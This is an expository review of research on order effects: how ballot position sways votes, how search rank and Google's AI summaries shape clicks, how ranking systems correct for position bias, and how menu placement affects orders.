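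Ho and Imai's article gives two figures for how much nonpartisan candidates gained from being listed first, three points in its abstract and two in its introduction. The table explains most of the difference, because the gain was close to two points in general elections and about three and a half in primaries. The general-election figure averages candidates for Superintendent of Education, the only nonpartisan office in the data, who gained 4.0 points, with candidates without a party who ran for other offices and gained almost nothing. With only one nonpartisan office, the data cannot show whether order mattered because the ballot carried no party labels or because few voters knew much about the job.

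Ballot order can also affect well-known candidates in primaries. Being listed first significantly helped Barbara Boxer in 1998 and Dianne Feinstein in 2000, when both were sitting senators. In the 1998 Republican primary for lieutenant governor, the runner-up, Richard Mountjoy, gained about nine points from being listed first.

Texas counties draw the ballot order for primaries separately, so their results avoid the problem of a single draw. Darren Grant studied 24 Texas contests held in 2014 and found that moving from last place to first gained a candidate nearly ten points in down-ballot races. Effects as large as the one claimed for Bush therefore occur, but in contests between members of the same party for offices that voters know little about. The Texas figure compares first place with last, so it should be larger than a California figure that compares first place with the average of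 the rest.

### How often order changes the winner

A two-point gain can change who wins only if the race is close. Researchers have therefore compared the estimated advantage of being listed first with the winner's margin, and Meredith and Salant collected the results from four studies.

| Elections | Races | Races in which the first-place advantage exceeded the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 1992 | 118 | 4 (3%) |
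| New York City Democratic primary, 1998 | 79 | 7 (9%) |
| California primaries, 1978–2002 | 59 | 7 (12%) |
| Australian House of Representatives | 595 | 40 (7%) |

The claim that ballot order might have changed the winner in up to 12% of primaries comes from the Californian row. Ho and Imai's text supports that figure, which amounts to seven races, but their chart's caption gives four, or 7%. Both figures are estimates of what might have happened if the order had not been rotated and every ballot had listed the runner-up first, as some jurisdictions do for a favoured candidate.

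Even where the order is fixed, these counts do not show how often it decided the result. If Ann beats Bob by one point and first place is worth two points, she may have won because of the order if she was listed first, but she won despite it if she was listed last. The winner was listed first in only five of the 40 close Australian races.

Meredith and Salant avoided this problem by counting winners directly. California's city councils and school boards use the drawn alphabet without rotation, so a candidate has the same place on every ballot in the race. Meredith and Salant reconstructed the order in 7,846 contested races from 1995 to 2008. If order made no difference, the winners would be spread evenly over the places. In the 523 races with five candidates for two seats, each place would then have produced about 209 winners.

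| Place on the ballot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 247 | 213 | 200 | 174 | 212 |

Across all 7,846 races, the candidate listed first won 55.1% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3%. The difference amounts to about 370 races, or about one in ten of those that first-listed candidates would otherwise have lost. Even in two-candidate races, the candidate listed first won 53.1% of the time.

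In races with at least two winners and two losers, candidates listed first won 52.3% of the time and those listed second won 45.4%. If voters were satisficing, or taking the first acceptable names, the two positions should do equally well, because a voter with two or three votes always has one left when she reaches the second candidate.

Perhaps many voters do not realise that they have more than one vote. In a sample of ballots from a 2006 school board election in Fullerton, where voters could choose three candidates, 66% of those who voted in the contest used all three votes and 25% used only one. Some of the 25% may have held back votes to help a favourite. Meredith and Salant worked out what would happen if every voter cast a single vote. If F is the chance that a candidate is unacceptable, the lead of each place over the next is approximately:

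first over second = (1 − F)²

second over third = F(1 − F)²

The observed gap of 6.9 points between first and second implies that F is about 0.74, which would put the second candidate about 5 points ahead of the third. The actual lead was 1.4 points. The first name therefore has an extra advantage that a fixed standard of acceptability does not explain.

Meredith and Salant found that candidates elected while listed first were 1.4 percentage points more likely to lose the next election, which they regard as only suggestive evidence that some were weaker candidates. Using the same lottery, Shi and Singleton found that when an educator listed first won a school board seat, the district raised teachers' salaries and fewer charter schools opened.

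### Which candidates gain most

Some candidates may gain much more than others, which an average does not show. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, extended the Californian local records to 29,076 elections from 1995 to 2021. All were nonpartisan, for offices ranging from the boards of small water districts to the councils of large cities.

Comparing average vote shares greatly exaggerates the effect of being listed first. Candidates listed first received 33% of the vote on average, and everyone else 22.9%. But in small fields, a larger share of candidates are listed first, and each candidate also gets more of the vote on average. Suppose order has no effect, and one race has two equal candidates while another has five. The two candidates listed first would average 35% and the other five 26%, a nine-point gap due entirely to field size. After adjusting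 for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues found that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. It raised the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points, close to Meredith and Salant's estimate from many of the same elections.

Freeder and colleagues then estimated the gain separately by race and gender, leaving out incumbents.

| Candidates | Gain in vote share from first place (points) |
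|---|---|
| White | 1.2 |
| Non-white | 1.9 |
| Men | 1.3 |
| Women | 1.5 |
| Non-white men | 1.8 |
| Non-white women | 2.2 |

The difference between white and non-white candidates is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the differences between men and women and between non-white men and non-white women are not. The contrast looks much larger when the outcome is winning office, where first place raised the chance of victory by almost nine percentage points for non-white women and just under 2.5 for white men.

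Freeder and colleagues think being listed first makes candidates more visible, which helps more if voters would otherwise overlook them. They note that candidates of colour raise less money than white candidates. They also consider whether being listed first offsets a penalty that some voters impose on non-white candidates. In two-candidate races in the less Democratic counties, non-white candidates listed second received about three points less than white candidates listed second, but the two groups did about equally well when listed first.

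County results are consistent with this. In the least Democratic quarter of counties, first place was worth about three points to non-white candidates and one point to white candidates, while in the most Democratic quarter the two gains were almost equal. The gain for non-white candidates also rose with the Hispanic share of the population. The regression estimates imply a gain of about half a point in a county that is 10% Hispanic and 2.6 points in one that is 50% Hispanic, while white candidates would gain about 1.2 points in both. One possible explanation is that Hispanic voters are more likely to support a Hispanic candidate once they notice the name. A similar analysis by the white share of the population showed no such pattern.

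Finer comparisons are less reliable. In presidential years, the difference between white and non-white candidates appeared mainly among women, with white women gaining 0.6 points and non-white women 3.4. In midterm years, it appeared mainly among men. No obvious theory predicts that switch, and such results can turn up by chance when researchers divide the data in many ways.

A form of the objection about one draw also applies here, because all local elections held on the same day use the same alphabet. When G is drawn early, candidates named Garcia and Gonzalez move up ballots across the state. The 29,076 elections therefore depend on far fewer draws, and only seven presidential elections fall within the period. Freeder and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if each contest were independent, so the true margins could be wider, especially for comparisons by race in a single type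 of election year.

The coding of race also contains some error, because Freeder and colleagues inferred it from first names and surnames. This may matter less than it seems, since many voters in these elections know little more about a candidate than the name.

### When voters use place to guess the party

Being listed first can also win or lose a candidate votes because of what voters think it means. In *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025) studied North Carolina judicial elections that had no party labels, although the presidential race at the top of the same ballot did. A loyal Republican who saw the Republican listed first for president might assume that the first judicial candidate was a Republican too.

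In North Carolina in 2016, a voter who assumed that the parties appeared in the same order in every race would have picked the wrong party's candidate for the state Supreme Court. Donald Trump was listed above Hillary Clinton, but Michael Morgan, the Democrats' choice for the court, was listed above the Republican incumbent, Robert Edmunds. In most counties, the party that won the presidential vote did worse in the judicial race or lost it.

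Arlotto and colleagues compared 13 statewide judicial races held between 2004 and 2016. Relative to the presidential race, the party order was reversed in six and the same in seven. They estimate that the reversal caused 11.8% of Democratic partisan voters and 15.4% of Republican ones to vote for the wrong party's judge. In a simplified version of their model, if v is the Democratic share of the presidential vote in a precinct, a reversal changes the Democratic judge's share by

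15.4 × (1 − v) − 11.8 × v percentage points.

The Democratic judge loses about nine points where Democrats have 90% of the vote and gains almost 13 where they have 10%, because so many Republicans there vote for the Democrat by mistake. In an evenly divided precinct, the two parties' errors nearly cancel, leaving a gain of about two points. North Carolina is close to evenly divided, and the average effect across the state was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that order did not matter.

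When Arlotto and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 judicial races with party labels, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that voters were using ballot position as a substitute for the label. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 95% range for Democrats runs from 4.0% to 19.6% and the comparison depends on six reversed races. For most of the period, ballots listed judges in ordinary alphabetical order, so the only element of chance was which party's candidate had the earlier surname.

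### Party lists and ranked ballots

Ballot order can affect campaigns as well as voters. Colombia assigns ballot positions to party lists by lottery, and Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz found in *How Campaigns Respond to Ballot Position* (2022) that campaigns placed at the top raised and spent more money. Comparing results across positions assigned by lottery captures all the effects of position, so part of the advantage in Colombia may come from better-funded campaigns. Ho and Imai think candidates in California are unlikely to adjust their campaigns to the order, because the draw comes so late.

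Ranked-choice ballots create another problem, because voters also put the candidates in order. Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, distinguishes ordinary position effects from "pattern ranking", in which a voter fills in the grid to make a shape. The best-known shape is a diagonal, made by ranking the candidates first, second, third and fourth in the order printed. Other shapes zigzag across the grid or bend once.

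Before the 2022 elections, Atsusaka showed ballots with candidates in fully random order to 258 people in Oakland and 354 in Alaska. Of 264 estimated position effects, 24 were statistically significant, somewhat more than the 13 or so expected by chance, but they followed almost no consistent pattern. The test could easily have missed modest effects. In the ten-candidate race for mayor of Oakland, for example, only about 26 people saw any given candidate in any given position.

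Evidence for pattern ranking was stronger. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, so if the ballot order is random and people rank by preference alone, each pattern of marks should appear on about 4.2% of ballots, however popular the candidates are. The diagonal appeared significantly more often. Atsusaka also asked the Alaskan respondents to rank the same candidates twice. In the House contest 31% made the same pattern of marks both times, and in the Senate contest 37% did, although at most 3% had seen the candidates in the same order twice.

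Shuffling the names spreads these votes across the candidates, so no one gains systematically. The votes still do not reflect preferences, however, and they could affect the result of a close contest. Such ballots may make up a smaller share in a real election than in an online survey, where people have less reason to take care.

### Where the effect is large, small or absent

The largest effects occur in primaries for minor offices, such as those in Texas, because the candidates share a party and few voters know them. In California's nonpartisan local elections, being listed first adds between one and two percentage points to a candidate's vote share. For major-party candidates in general elections, the average effect may be zero, and in California it is unlikely to be much more than one point.

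The type of office matters within local elections too. Freeder and colleagues found the largest gains in contests for treasurer, clerk, school board and county legislator. The gain for mayoral candidates was smaller and not statistically significant. But Ho and Imai found no clear pattern by office in general elections, and in primaries the effect was sometimes larger for major offices.

The cognitive-cost model predicts larger effects on longer ballots, and most of the evidence supports this. Ho and Imai found that the effect increased roughly in line with the number of candidates. In the single-seat races that Meredith and Salant studied, the advantage of being listed first was 1.3 points with two candidates, 1.5 with three, 2.1 with four and 3.8 with five. The last figure has a margin of error of almost three points, and crowded races may differ from others in ways besides ballot length.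 However, Freeder and colleagues studied more elections and found fairly similar effects in races of all sizes.

Local elections held on the same day as a presidential election might also produce larger effects, because they draw in people who came to vote for president and know little about the local candidates. Freeder and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.5 points in those elections, 1.4 in local elections held with the midterms and 1.1 in local elections held separately. Chance could explain the difference between the highest and lowest figures (p = 0.12). Meredith and Salant found a similarly uncertain difference in the probability of winning. Voting by mail gives people more time with the ballot, but this does not seem to reduce the effect much. Since 2012, more than half of California's voters in statewide elections have voted by mail, and the effect in local races has barely changed.

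Well-known candidates also benefit from being listed first. In the races Meredith and Salant studied, being listed first raised incumbents' chance of winning by two percentage points more than it raised other candidates' chance. In races with five or more candidates, strong candidates also gained more votes from being listed first than weak ones did. If the advantage came only from uninformed voters marking the top name, it would be the same for every candidate.

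## Clicks on search results: records and shuffled rankings

A search engine can change the order of its results at every search and record what each user does next, whereas a county draws its ballot order once per election. Researchers who study clicks therefore have far more data than those who study votes. But ordinary search records mix the effect of rank with the effect of quality, because search engines are designed to put the best results first.

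### How concentrated clicks are

Most clicks on Google's ranked results go to the first three. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the searches of Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer in January and February 2026. On searches where a browser extension had removed an AI-written summary from the top of the page, the first result got 0.23 clicks per search, the second 0.09 and the third 0.05. No lower rank got more than 0.03. The first result got about half of the clicks on ranked results, and the first three got about four fifths. People may click differently on searches for which Google doesn't write a summary.

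### What AI summaries have done to clicks

Google calls these summaries AI Overviews and usually puts them above all the results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, covers 68,879 searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session more often after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%).

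These figures can't show that the summaries caused the difference, because Google does not add summaries at random. They appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types a whole question may want a single fact and leave without clicking, unlike someone who types "facebook" to reach the site. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so it probably put some searches in the wrong group.

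Agarwal and Sen avoided the problem by choosing at random who saw the summaries. For two weeks, 396 people used Google as usual, while the extension hid the summaries from another 374 and moved the results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or were unsure. Google wrote a summary for about 42% of their 70,132 searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who did not, a fall of 38%. The share of searches without any such click rose from 54% to 72%. In ProMarket, they later put the fall in clicks at 39.8%.

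On searches for which Google had no summary, the two groups clicked at about the same rate, 0.63 and 0.66. This is what we would expect, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The summaries made no measurable difference to how often people searched or clicked on adverts, or to how satisfied they were with Google.

The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. On those searches, people averaged 0.32 clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. When the summary appeared lower down, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69. Google chose where to put each summary, so the two kinds of search may differ in other ways, and Agarwal and Sen do not claim to have measured the effect of the summary's position.

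| Clicks per search, summary at the top | Summary shown | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Second result | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Third result | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Each of the top three results lost roughly half of its clicks or a little more. The cascade model predicts a pattern like this, because readers who find their answer in the summary never reach the results. But the summary also pushes every result further down the screen, and a position effect alone could reduce clicks on each by a similar share. Taking away the summary removes both effects at once, so the experiment can't separate them.

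Agarwal and Sen also sent 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches by people using ordinary Google. Many of those sent to AI Mode uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so the comparison is only exploratory.

### Why the click curve is too steep

The fall from 0.23 clicks for the first result to 0.09 for the second is probably larger than the position effect. In the examination model, with β for the chance that a reader looks at a place and α for the average appeal of the results there, comparing rank 2 with rank 1 gives

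ratio of click rates = (β₂ / β₁) × (α₂ / α₁)

Suppose readers look at the second place 60% as often as the first, and the results there are 70% as appealing. The second place then gets 42% as many clicks as the first. Moving a result from first to second place would reduce its clicks by 40%, but attributing the whole gap to position would put the reduction at 58%.

Demsyn-Jones (2024), in *Position Bias in Features*, shows that raw click rates exaggerate the effect of position whenever a search engine has some ability to put better results higher. He cites randomised studies from several large services that found this error in practice. The exaggeration grows as the search engine gets better at ranking results.

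### The same website at different ranks

One way to remove differences in quality is to follow a single website as it moves up and down in the rankings. Glick, Richards and colleagues did this in *How Does Ranking Affect User Choice in Online Search?* (2014), using records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, from November 2010 to January 2011. Bing's ranking software was fairly new and unstable, and the same site often changed rank for the same search within weeks.

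They wanted searches for which each site's relevance stayed constant. This ruled out news, searches for a particular site, searches crowded with adverts, and ambiguous words such as "eclipse", which could mean a solar eclipse, a piece of software or a vampire novel. Only four searches remained: "free movies", "fun games", "phone numbers" and "sports". The table shows click rates for two leading sites in each of two searches. The last column shows how far the odds of a click fall from rank 1 to rank 2.

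| Site | Search | Click rate at rank 1 | Click rate at rank 2 | Fall in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phonenumber.com | "phone numbers" | 29.5% | 16.8% | 52% |
| whitepages.com | "phone numbers" | 27.4% | 15.4% | 52% |
| sports.yahoo.com | "sports" | 27.3% | 19.4% | 36% |
| espn.go.com | "sports" | 20.7% | 13.2% | 42% |

The two telephone directories come close to a real version of the swap experiment, since one usually ranked second when the other ranked first. At the same rank, their click rates differ by about two percentage points or less, but either directory's rate falls by about 12 points when it moves from first to second. Glick and colleagues, using all the sites and controlling statistically for relevance, estimate that dropping from rank 1 to rank 2 cuts the odds of a click by one third to two thirds, depending on the search.

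Microsoft supplied the data and paid for part of the work. Two of the four researchers, Richards and Sapozhnikov, worked for Keystone Strategy, which received money from Microsoft. Paul Seabright of the Toulouse School of Economics also received money from Microsoft. The fourth, Mark Glick, worked at the University of Utah. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe had recently been asking how far search engines could steer traffic to websites. Microsoft competed with Google, the market leader, and stood to gain from evidence that rank matters a great deal.

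Some of the changes in rank were not random. Fox Sports usually ranked third for "sports", but in the 875 searches where it ranked first, people clicked on it 72% of the time, compared with 27% for Yahoo. Position can't explain such a jump, because Fox was no more popular than ESPN at ranks 2 and 3. Those 875 searches must have been unusual in some way, perhaps because they came from people who wanted Fox. The rates in the table are more reliable, since each is based on more than 13,000 views, but the changes in rank behind them may not have been random either.

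Glick and colleagues also concluded that a high rank helps a site mainly by associating it with the search engine's reputation, and only partly by making it easier to notice. They considered the evidence for this only suggestive. If they are right, a well-known site should gain less from the top position than an obscure one.

### Adverts that only just won their place

Search engines sell advertising space by auction, so an advert's position also depends on how good it is and how much the advertiser will pay. According to Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, Narayanan and Kalyanam dealt with this by using advertisers' quality scores in a regression discontinuity design, which compares adverts with nearly tied scores. The advert with the slightly higher score takes the higher place. Since the adverts are almost identical except for position, a sudden change in clicks at the point where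 their scores are equal measures the position effect.

An advertiser usually doesn't know its competitors' scores, but Narayanan and Kalyanam had daily data on one advertiser and its main rivals. A simple comparison of averages suggested very large position effects, but comparing near ties gave much smaller ones, and only at some positions. Position mattered more for smaller advertisers and less when the search named a particular brand or product. The design does not measure effects for adverts that win or lose by a wide margin, which may differ.

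Goldman and Rao (2015), both at Microsoft, found another way to use existing records. In *Experiments as Instruments*, they reused experiments that a major search engine had run for business reasons. The effect of position differed by up to 100% between types of advert. When someone searched for a brand, competitors' adverts gained much more from a higher place than the brand's own advert did. People looking for a particular brand will probably find it anywhere on the page, but they are less likely to notice a competitor's advert lower down.

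This finding matters beyond advertising because the examination model multiplies the appeal of every result at a given place by the same β. The auctions similarly assume that moving up raises every advert's click rate by the same factor, an assumption that Goldman and Rao strongly rejected.

### Testing the cascade model

The most direct method is to alter the rankings that real users see. When Craswell and Taylor did this, the cascade model explained clicks in the early ranks better than two simpler models, one in which some users click on the first result whatever it is and one in which attention fades with rank.

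The cascade model fits much less well on Thumbtack, a website where people hire plumbers, house cleaners and wedding planners. Demsyn-Jones (2022) studies customer behavior there in *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*. The outcome he studies is a contact, in which a customer chooses a professional and sends details of the job. The site also records scrolling, which shows roughly how far down each customer read.

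Some Thumbtack customers stop partway down the list without contacting anyone, which the strict cascade model does not allow. A notable minority contact several professionals, and those who contact exactly two write to the lower-ranked one first about 30% of the time. Even customers who scroll a long way make many more contacts near the top of the list than far down it. Under the model, most of their contacts would be far down, because each customer would contact the last professional she looked at.

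The difference probably comes from what people are trying to do. Someone looking for a web page can stop once they find it, but someone hiring a plumber has reason to compare several and keep a backup. Even among customers who had scrolled past at least ten professionals, contact rates fell more steeply down the list than Thumbtack's own estimates of quality did. This suggests that position affects choices even after people have scrolled far enough to see the alternatives, though they may not have considered every professional who appeared on the screen.

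### What a shuffle costs

In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) measured how much shuffling results harms users of two Google services, one for searching personal email and one for searching stored files. They compared shuffling all the top results with swapping only two neighbouring results.

Their measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is an average of scores across searches. A search scores 1 if the user clicks on the first result, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A lower average means that users had to go further down the list to find what they wanted.

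| Change to the ranking | Email search | File search |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the top three (email) or top five (files) | −13.9% | −31.0% |
| Swap ranks 1 and 2 | −6.8% | −12.4% |
| Swap ranks 2 and 3 | −0.6% | +3.8% |

The changes in the last row could be due to chance, as could those from swaps further down. Almost all the loss from swapping comes from the top pair.

The neighbour swaps produced almost the same estimates of the position effect as the full shuffle, so the less disruptive method lost little accuracy. The match supports the assumption that a position's effect does not depend much on the surrounding results, at least on these services, where a search typically returns about five results. On both services, the raw click rates fell more steeply with rank than the estimates from the swaps.

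Thumbtack chose the neighbour swaps partly because a full shuffle would be costly and partly because it might change the behaviour it was supposed to measure. Demsyn-Jones points out that customers who see a very poor order may stop trusting the ranking and look at a fixed number of professionals without favouring the top. The shuffle would then underestimate the position effect on ordinary pages. The same objection applies to any experiment that makes a list visibly worse.

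Thumbtack left the rankings unchanged for half of its traffic. For each search in the other half, it picked one of 11 pairs of ranks at random and swapped the professionals at those ranks if the list was long enough. Ten pairs were adjacent, from ranks 1 and 2 down to ranks 10 and 11. The other was ranks 11 and 19, which showed how much the effect fell over the second page. Thumbtack avoided rank 20 because the last place on a page tends to get extra contacts.

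For each pair, the calculation adds up the click or contact rates of both options in the lower place and divides the result by the sum of their rates in the upper place. The earlier example of results A and B shows how this works. At rank 1, A drew 30 clicks per 100 views and B drew 22. At rank 2, they drew 20 and 15. The value of rank 2 relative to rank 1 is

(20 + 15) / (30 + 22) = 0.67

In the original order, A had 30 clicks at the top and B had 15 below it, so rank 2 would have been worth only 0.50 of rank 1 on the raw curve. Swapping them counts both results equally in both places, which removes the difference in quality. To compare ranks that nobody swapped directly, engineers multiply the ratios. If rank 2 is worth 0.67 of rank 1 and rank 3 is worth 0.8 of rank 2, then rank 3 is worth 0.67 × 0.8, or 0.54, of rank 1.

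Thumbtack found a large position effect that fell quickly over the first few ranks and then flattened. The effect was much smaller than the company had earlier estimated from ordinary records. Rank 10, at the bottom of the first page, did slightly better than rank 9, which the cascade model does not predict. The share of visitors who contacted anyone was 0.47% lower in the half of the traffic where results were swapped, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

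### Hotels in random order

Clicking is free, and a person who clicks on a poor result can go back, so a ranking that changes clicks may not change purchases. Ursu tested whether rank also affects what people buy, using data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers its usual ranking and others the same kind of list in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months, in which hotels appeared about 4.5 million times.

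In the random lists, customers were more likely to open the page of a hotel near the top, but once they had opened it, the hotel's rank made no difference to whether they booked. A high rank therefore leads to more bookings only by getting more people to look at the hotel. For example, if one in ten people who open a hotel's page book a room, and 50 people open it when the hotel is low on the list but 100 when it is near the top, the higher rank doubles its bookings from five to ten.

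Under Expedia's own ranking, people who opened a hotel's page were also more likely to book if the hotel was high in the list. The random lists show that this difference arose because Expedia had succeeded in putting suitable hotels first. Without the random lists, it would have looked like evidence that a high position makes a hotel more attractive even after people have opened its page.

Ursu also used a version of Weitzman's search model to estimate the position effect in dollars. The average was $2.64, compared with as much as $35 in earlier studies without random rankings. Those studies used other data and methods, so the lack of random rankings may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the same direction as at Google and Thumbtack.

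She then tested whether rank works through effort or expectations. Expedia sometimes inserted an "opaque offer", an advert for an unnamed hotel at a discount, at certain positions in the list. The advert pushed the hotels below it further down the page for a reason unrelated to their quality, and people opened those hotels' pages less often. Ursu concluded that position works through the effort of searching. The test is good evidence that effort matters, though an advert may also distract people from the hotels beneath it. It does not rule out a separate role for expectations, which Fong and colleagues found in their laboratory experiment.

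In a simulation, Ursu ranked the hotels by how much her model predicted customers would like them. This ranking almost doubled the estimated benefit to customers, with an average gain of $28.69, at least 40% of which came from less search effort. Bookings rose much less, by at least 2.55%.

### Counting a click at a low place for more

Once engineers know how often people look at each position, they can correct the click records with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the probability (the "propensity") that people examine the position where it occurred. A click counts once at a position people always examine and four times (1/0.25) at a position they examine 25% of the time, because only one in four of the people who would have clicked on the result had they seen it actually looked at it.

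For a result that has appeared n times, the estimate is

appeal = (1/n) × sum of 1/β over all its clicks

where β is the examination probability of the place the result held when it drew each click. Suppose result C always appears in first place and result D always appears further down.

| | Result C | Result D |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who examine its place | 100% | 25% |
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
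| Clicks | 200 | 80 |
| Raw click rate | 20% | 8% |
| Weight of each click | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted clicks | 200 | 320 |
| Estimated appeal | 20% | 32% |

The raw click rates suggest that C is much better, but D appeals to a larger share of the people who look at it. The model predicts that D would have a click rate of 32% in first place.

The correction also makes chance errors larger. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way for C's appeal but almost seven for D's, because the weight of four also multiplies the random variation in D's clicks. The problem is worst for new results in low places. If only 1% of readers examine a place, a single click there counts as 100, and a result that has appeared only once could jump to the top of the list because of that click. Engineers can cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but leaves some of the original bias.

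Wrong weights can do more harm than no weights. If engineers mistook the raw click curve for the examination probabilities, they might assume that readers look at D's place only 10% of the time. D's 80 clicks would then count as 800, giving it an appeal of 80%. Using simulations and algebra, Demsyn-Jones found that weights from raw click rates lead to very poor rankings, and that getting the weights right matters more than the choice of formula.

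The method also relies on the assumptions of the examination model. It assumes that β is the same for every result at a given place, which Goldman and Rao found to be false for adverts. It also assumes that a reader who looks at a result judges it the same way wherever it appears. If people trust the top result more, some of its clicks come from that trust, and dividing by the examination probability will not remove them. Weighting also cannot correct for a result that nobody has looked at, because it has no clicks to multiply.

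Google's engineers tested the correction by training one ranking system on raw clicks and another on weighted ones, using about four million searches. The weighted version improved the mean reciprocal rank by 2.14% in email search but by only 0.15% in file search. The engineers calculated these scores with the same weights they used for training, so the result depends partly on those weights being right.

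Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate the examination probabilities without swapping any results. Their method uses the current estimate of each result's appeal to estimate how often people look at each position, then uses that to update the estimate of appeal, and repeats. It estimates appeal from features of the emails and files, because each item belongs to one person and gets very few clicks. The estimated position effects were fairly close to those from the swaps, and weights based on them improved email search by 1.95% but did not improve file search. The method depends on a good model of appeal, which is also what the engineers are trying to build.

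### Rankings that keep themselves in place

A system that learns from clicks without correcting for position can treat the effects of its own past rankings as evidence of quality. Suppose result E appeals to 30% of the people who look at it and result F to 40%, and people click whichever results appeal to them. Every reader looks at the first result, and half look at the second. If E starts on top, the records will show clicks on E from 30% of readers and on F from only 20%, although F appeals to more of the people who see it.

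| | Place | Appeal | Raw click rate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result E | 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Result F | 2 | 40% | 20% | 40% |

A system that ranks by raw clicks will keep E on top, and next month's records will again show E with more clicks. More data will only make the wrong order look more certain. To overtake E, F would have to appeal to more than 60% of the people who look at it, twice E's share. The weighted estimates put F first immediately. F then gets 40 clicks per 100 views and E gets 15, for a total of 55 instead of 50.

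The first order may have been an accident, or it may have been right at the time and then gone out of date. Either way, a new result starts at a disadvantage unrelated to its quality. Karra Taniskidou and colleagues described this loop at Amazon. It was also a practical worry at Thumbtack, where a professional's past contact rate is one of the strongest inputs to the ranking system. Demsyn-Jones warns that using raw contact rates would cement the position of the leading professionals, while those at the bottom would face "a severe uphill battle".

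Correcting too strongly for position causes the opposite error. If engineers wrongly believe that only 30% of readers examine second place, they will overestimate the appeal of any result there. For example, result G appeals to 20% of the people who look at it and has a raw click rate of 10% in second place. Dividing by 30% gives it a score of 33%, which moves it above E, although G is a third less appealing. E is then in second place, where the same error raises its score to 50% and moves it back up. The two can keep swapping places even if the results themselves stay the same.

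Thumbtack had made a mild version of this mistake. Its old weights came from ordinary records, so they gave professionals at the bottom too much credit for each contact and those at the top too little. After the swap experiment, the company replaced the weights and tested the new ranking system on randomly chosen visitors. The share who contacted at least one professional rose by 1.6%, and the share who found a match, meaning that both sides were interested, rose by 1.7%. A later version that also used inverse propensity weighting in training raised these shares by a further 0.7% and 0.9%, though chance could more easily explain those gains (p = 0.08 and 0.05). Both versions included other changes, so the new weights may not account for all of the improvement.

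## Experiments with menus, shelves and choice screens

Restaurant trade magazines have long advised owners to put the dishes they most want to sell at the top or bottom of each list. Dayan and Bar-Hillel (2011) found no research behind this advice and tested it in *Nudge to nobesity II*. On their menus, dishes benefited as much from being listed last as from being listed first. On ballots and search pages the top position usually does best, while other displays favour the middle.

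### A pizzeria menu and a café

Dayan and Bar-Hillel gave 240 students at the Hebrew University a menu without prices, copied from an Israeli pizzeria chain. It listed four appetizers, ten main courses, six soft drinks and eight desserts, and each student chose one item from each category. One student would win their chosen meal in a lottery.

Sixty students saw each of the four versions of the menu. The second version reversed every list in the first, so 1, 2, 3, 4 became 4, 3, 2, 1. The third reversed each half of a list separately, so 1, 2, 3, 4 became 2, 1, 4, 3, and the fourth did both. Reversing the whole list shows whether items are chosen more often at the top than at the bottom, and reversing each half shows whether they are chosen more often at the ends than in the middle.

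Students chose from the upper half of a list 50.5% of the time, so the top had no advantage. There was an advantage to being at or near either end, where items that moved between the middle and the ends got 56% of their orders. Of the 16 most popular of these items, 15 did better at or near an end, although no single item's gain was statistically significant.

The second experiment took place in a Tel Aviv café with seven tables, where customers paid for what they ordered. The café alternated between its standard menu and a version that rearranged three categories, moving 16 of their 20 items from the middle to the ends or the reverse. It used each menu for 15 days, with the same mix of weekdays. The categories were alcoholic coffees (four items), soft drinks (six) and desserts (ten), and the waiters recorded 951 orders from them.

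| Item | Orders at or near an end | Orders in or near the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Croissant | 18 | 9 |
| Coke or Diet Coke | 78 | 50 |
| Mineral water | 51 | 45 |
| Banana bread | 24 | 28 |
| All 16 items that moved | 383 | 313 |

On average, an item got 22% more orders at or near an end. Dayan and Bar-Hillel write in their abstract that items there were "up to twice as popular", but in the café only the croissant reached that figure. With just 27 croissant orders, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time even if position had no effect.

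Later work has treated the largest effect as typical. *Long-Term Effectiveness of a Multi-Strategy Choice Architecture Intervention*, a trial in Australian high-school canteens, put the least healthy items in the middle of its online menus. The reason it gave was that research suggests items there are "two times less likely" to sell than those at the beginning or end. In the café, items in the middle got about 18% fewer orders on average, not 50% fewer.

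### What the café leaves open

Each item is compared with itself at the same price, so the result can't be due to the café putting its best desserts at the ends. Alternating the menus also rules out most effects of weather and season. But the café never reversed its lists, so the effect of being listed first can't be separated from the effect of being listed last. Customers chose from the upper half of a list 59% of the time, but this may only be because the more popular items were there.

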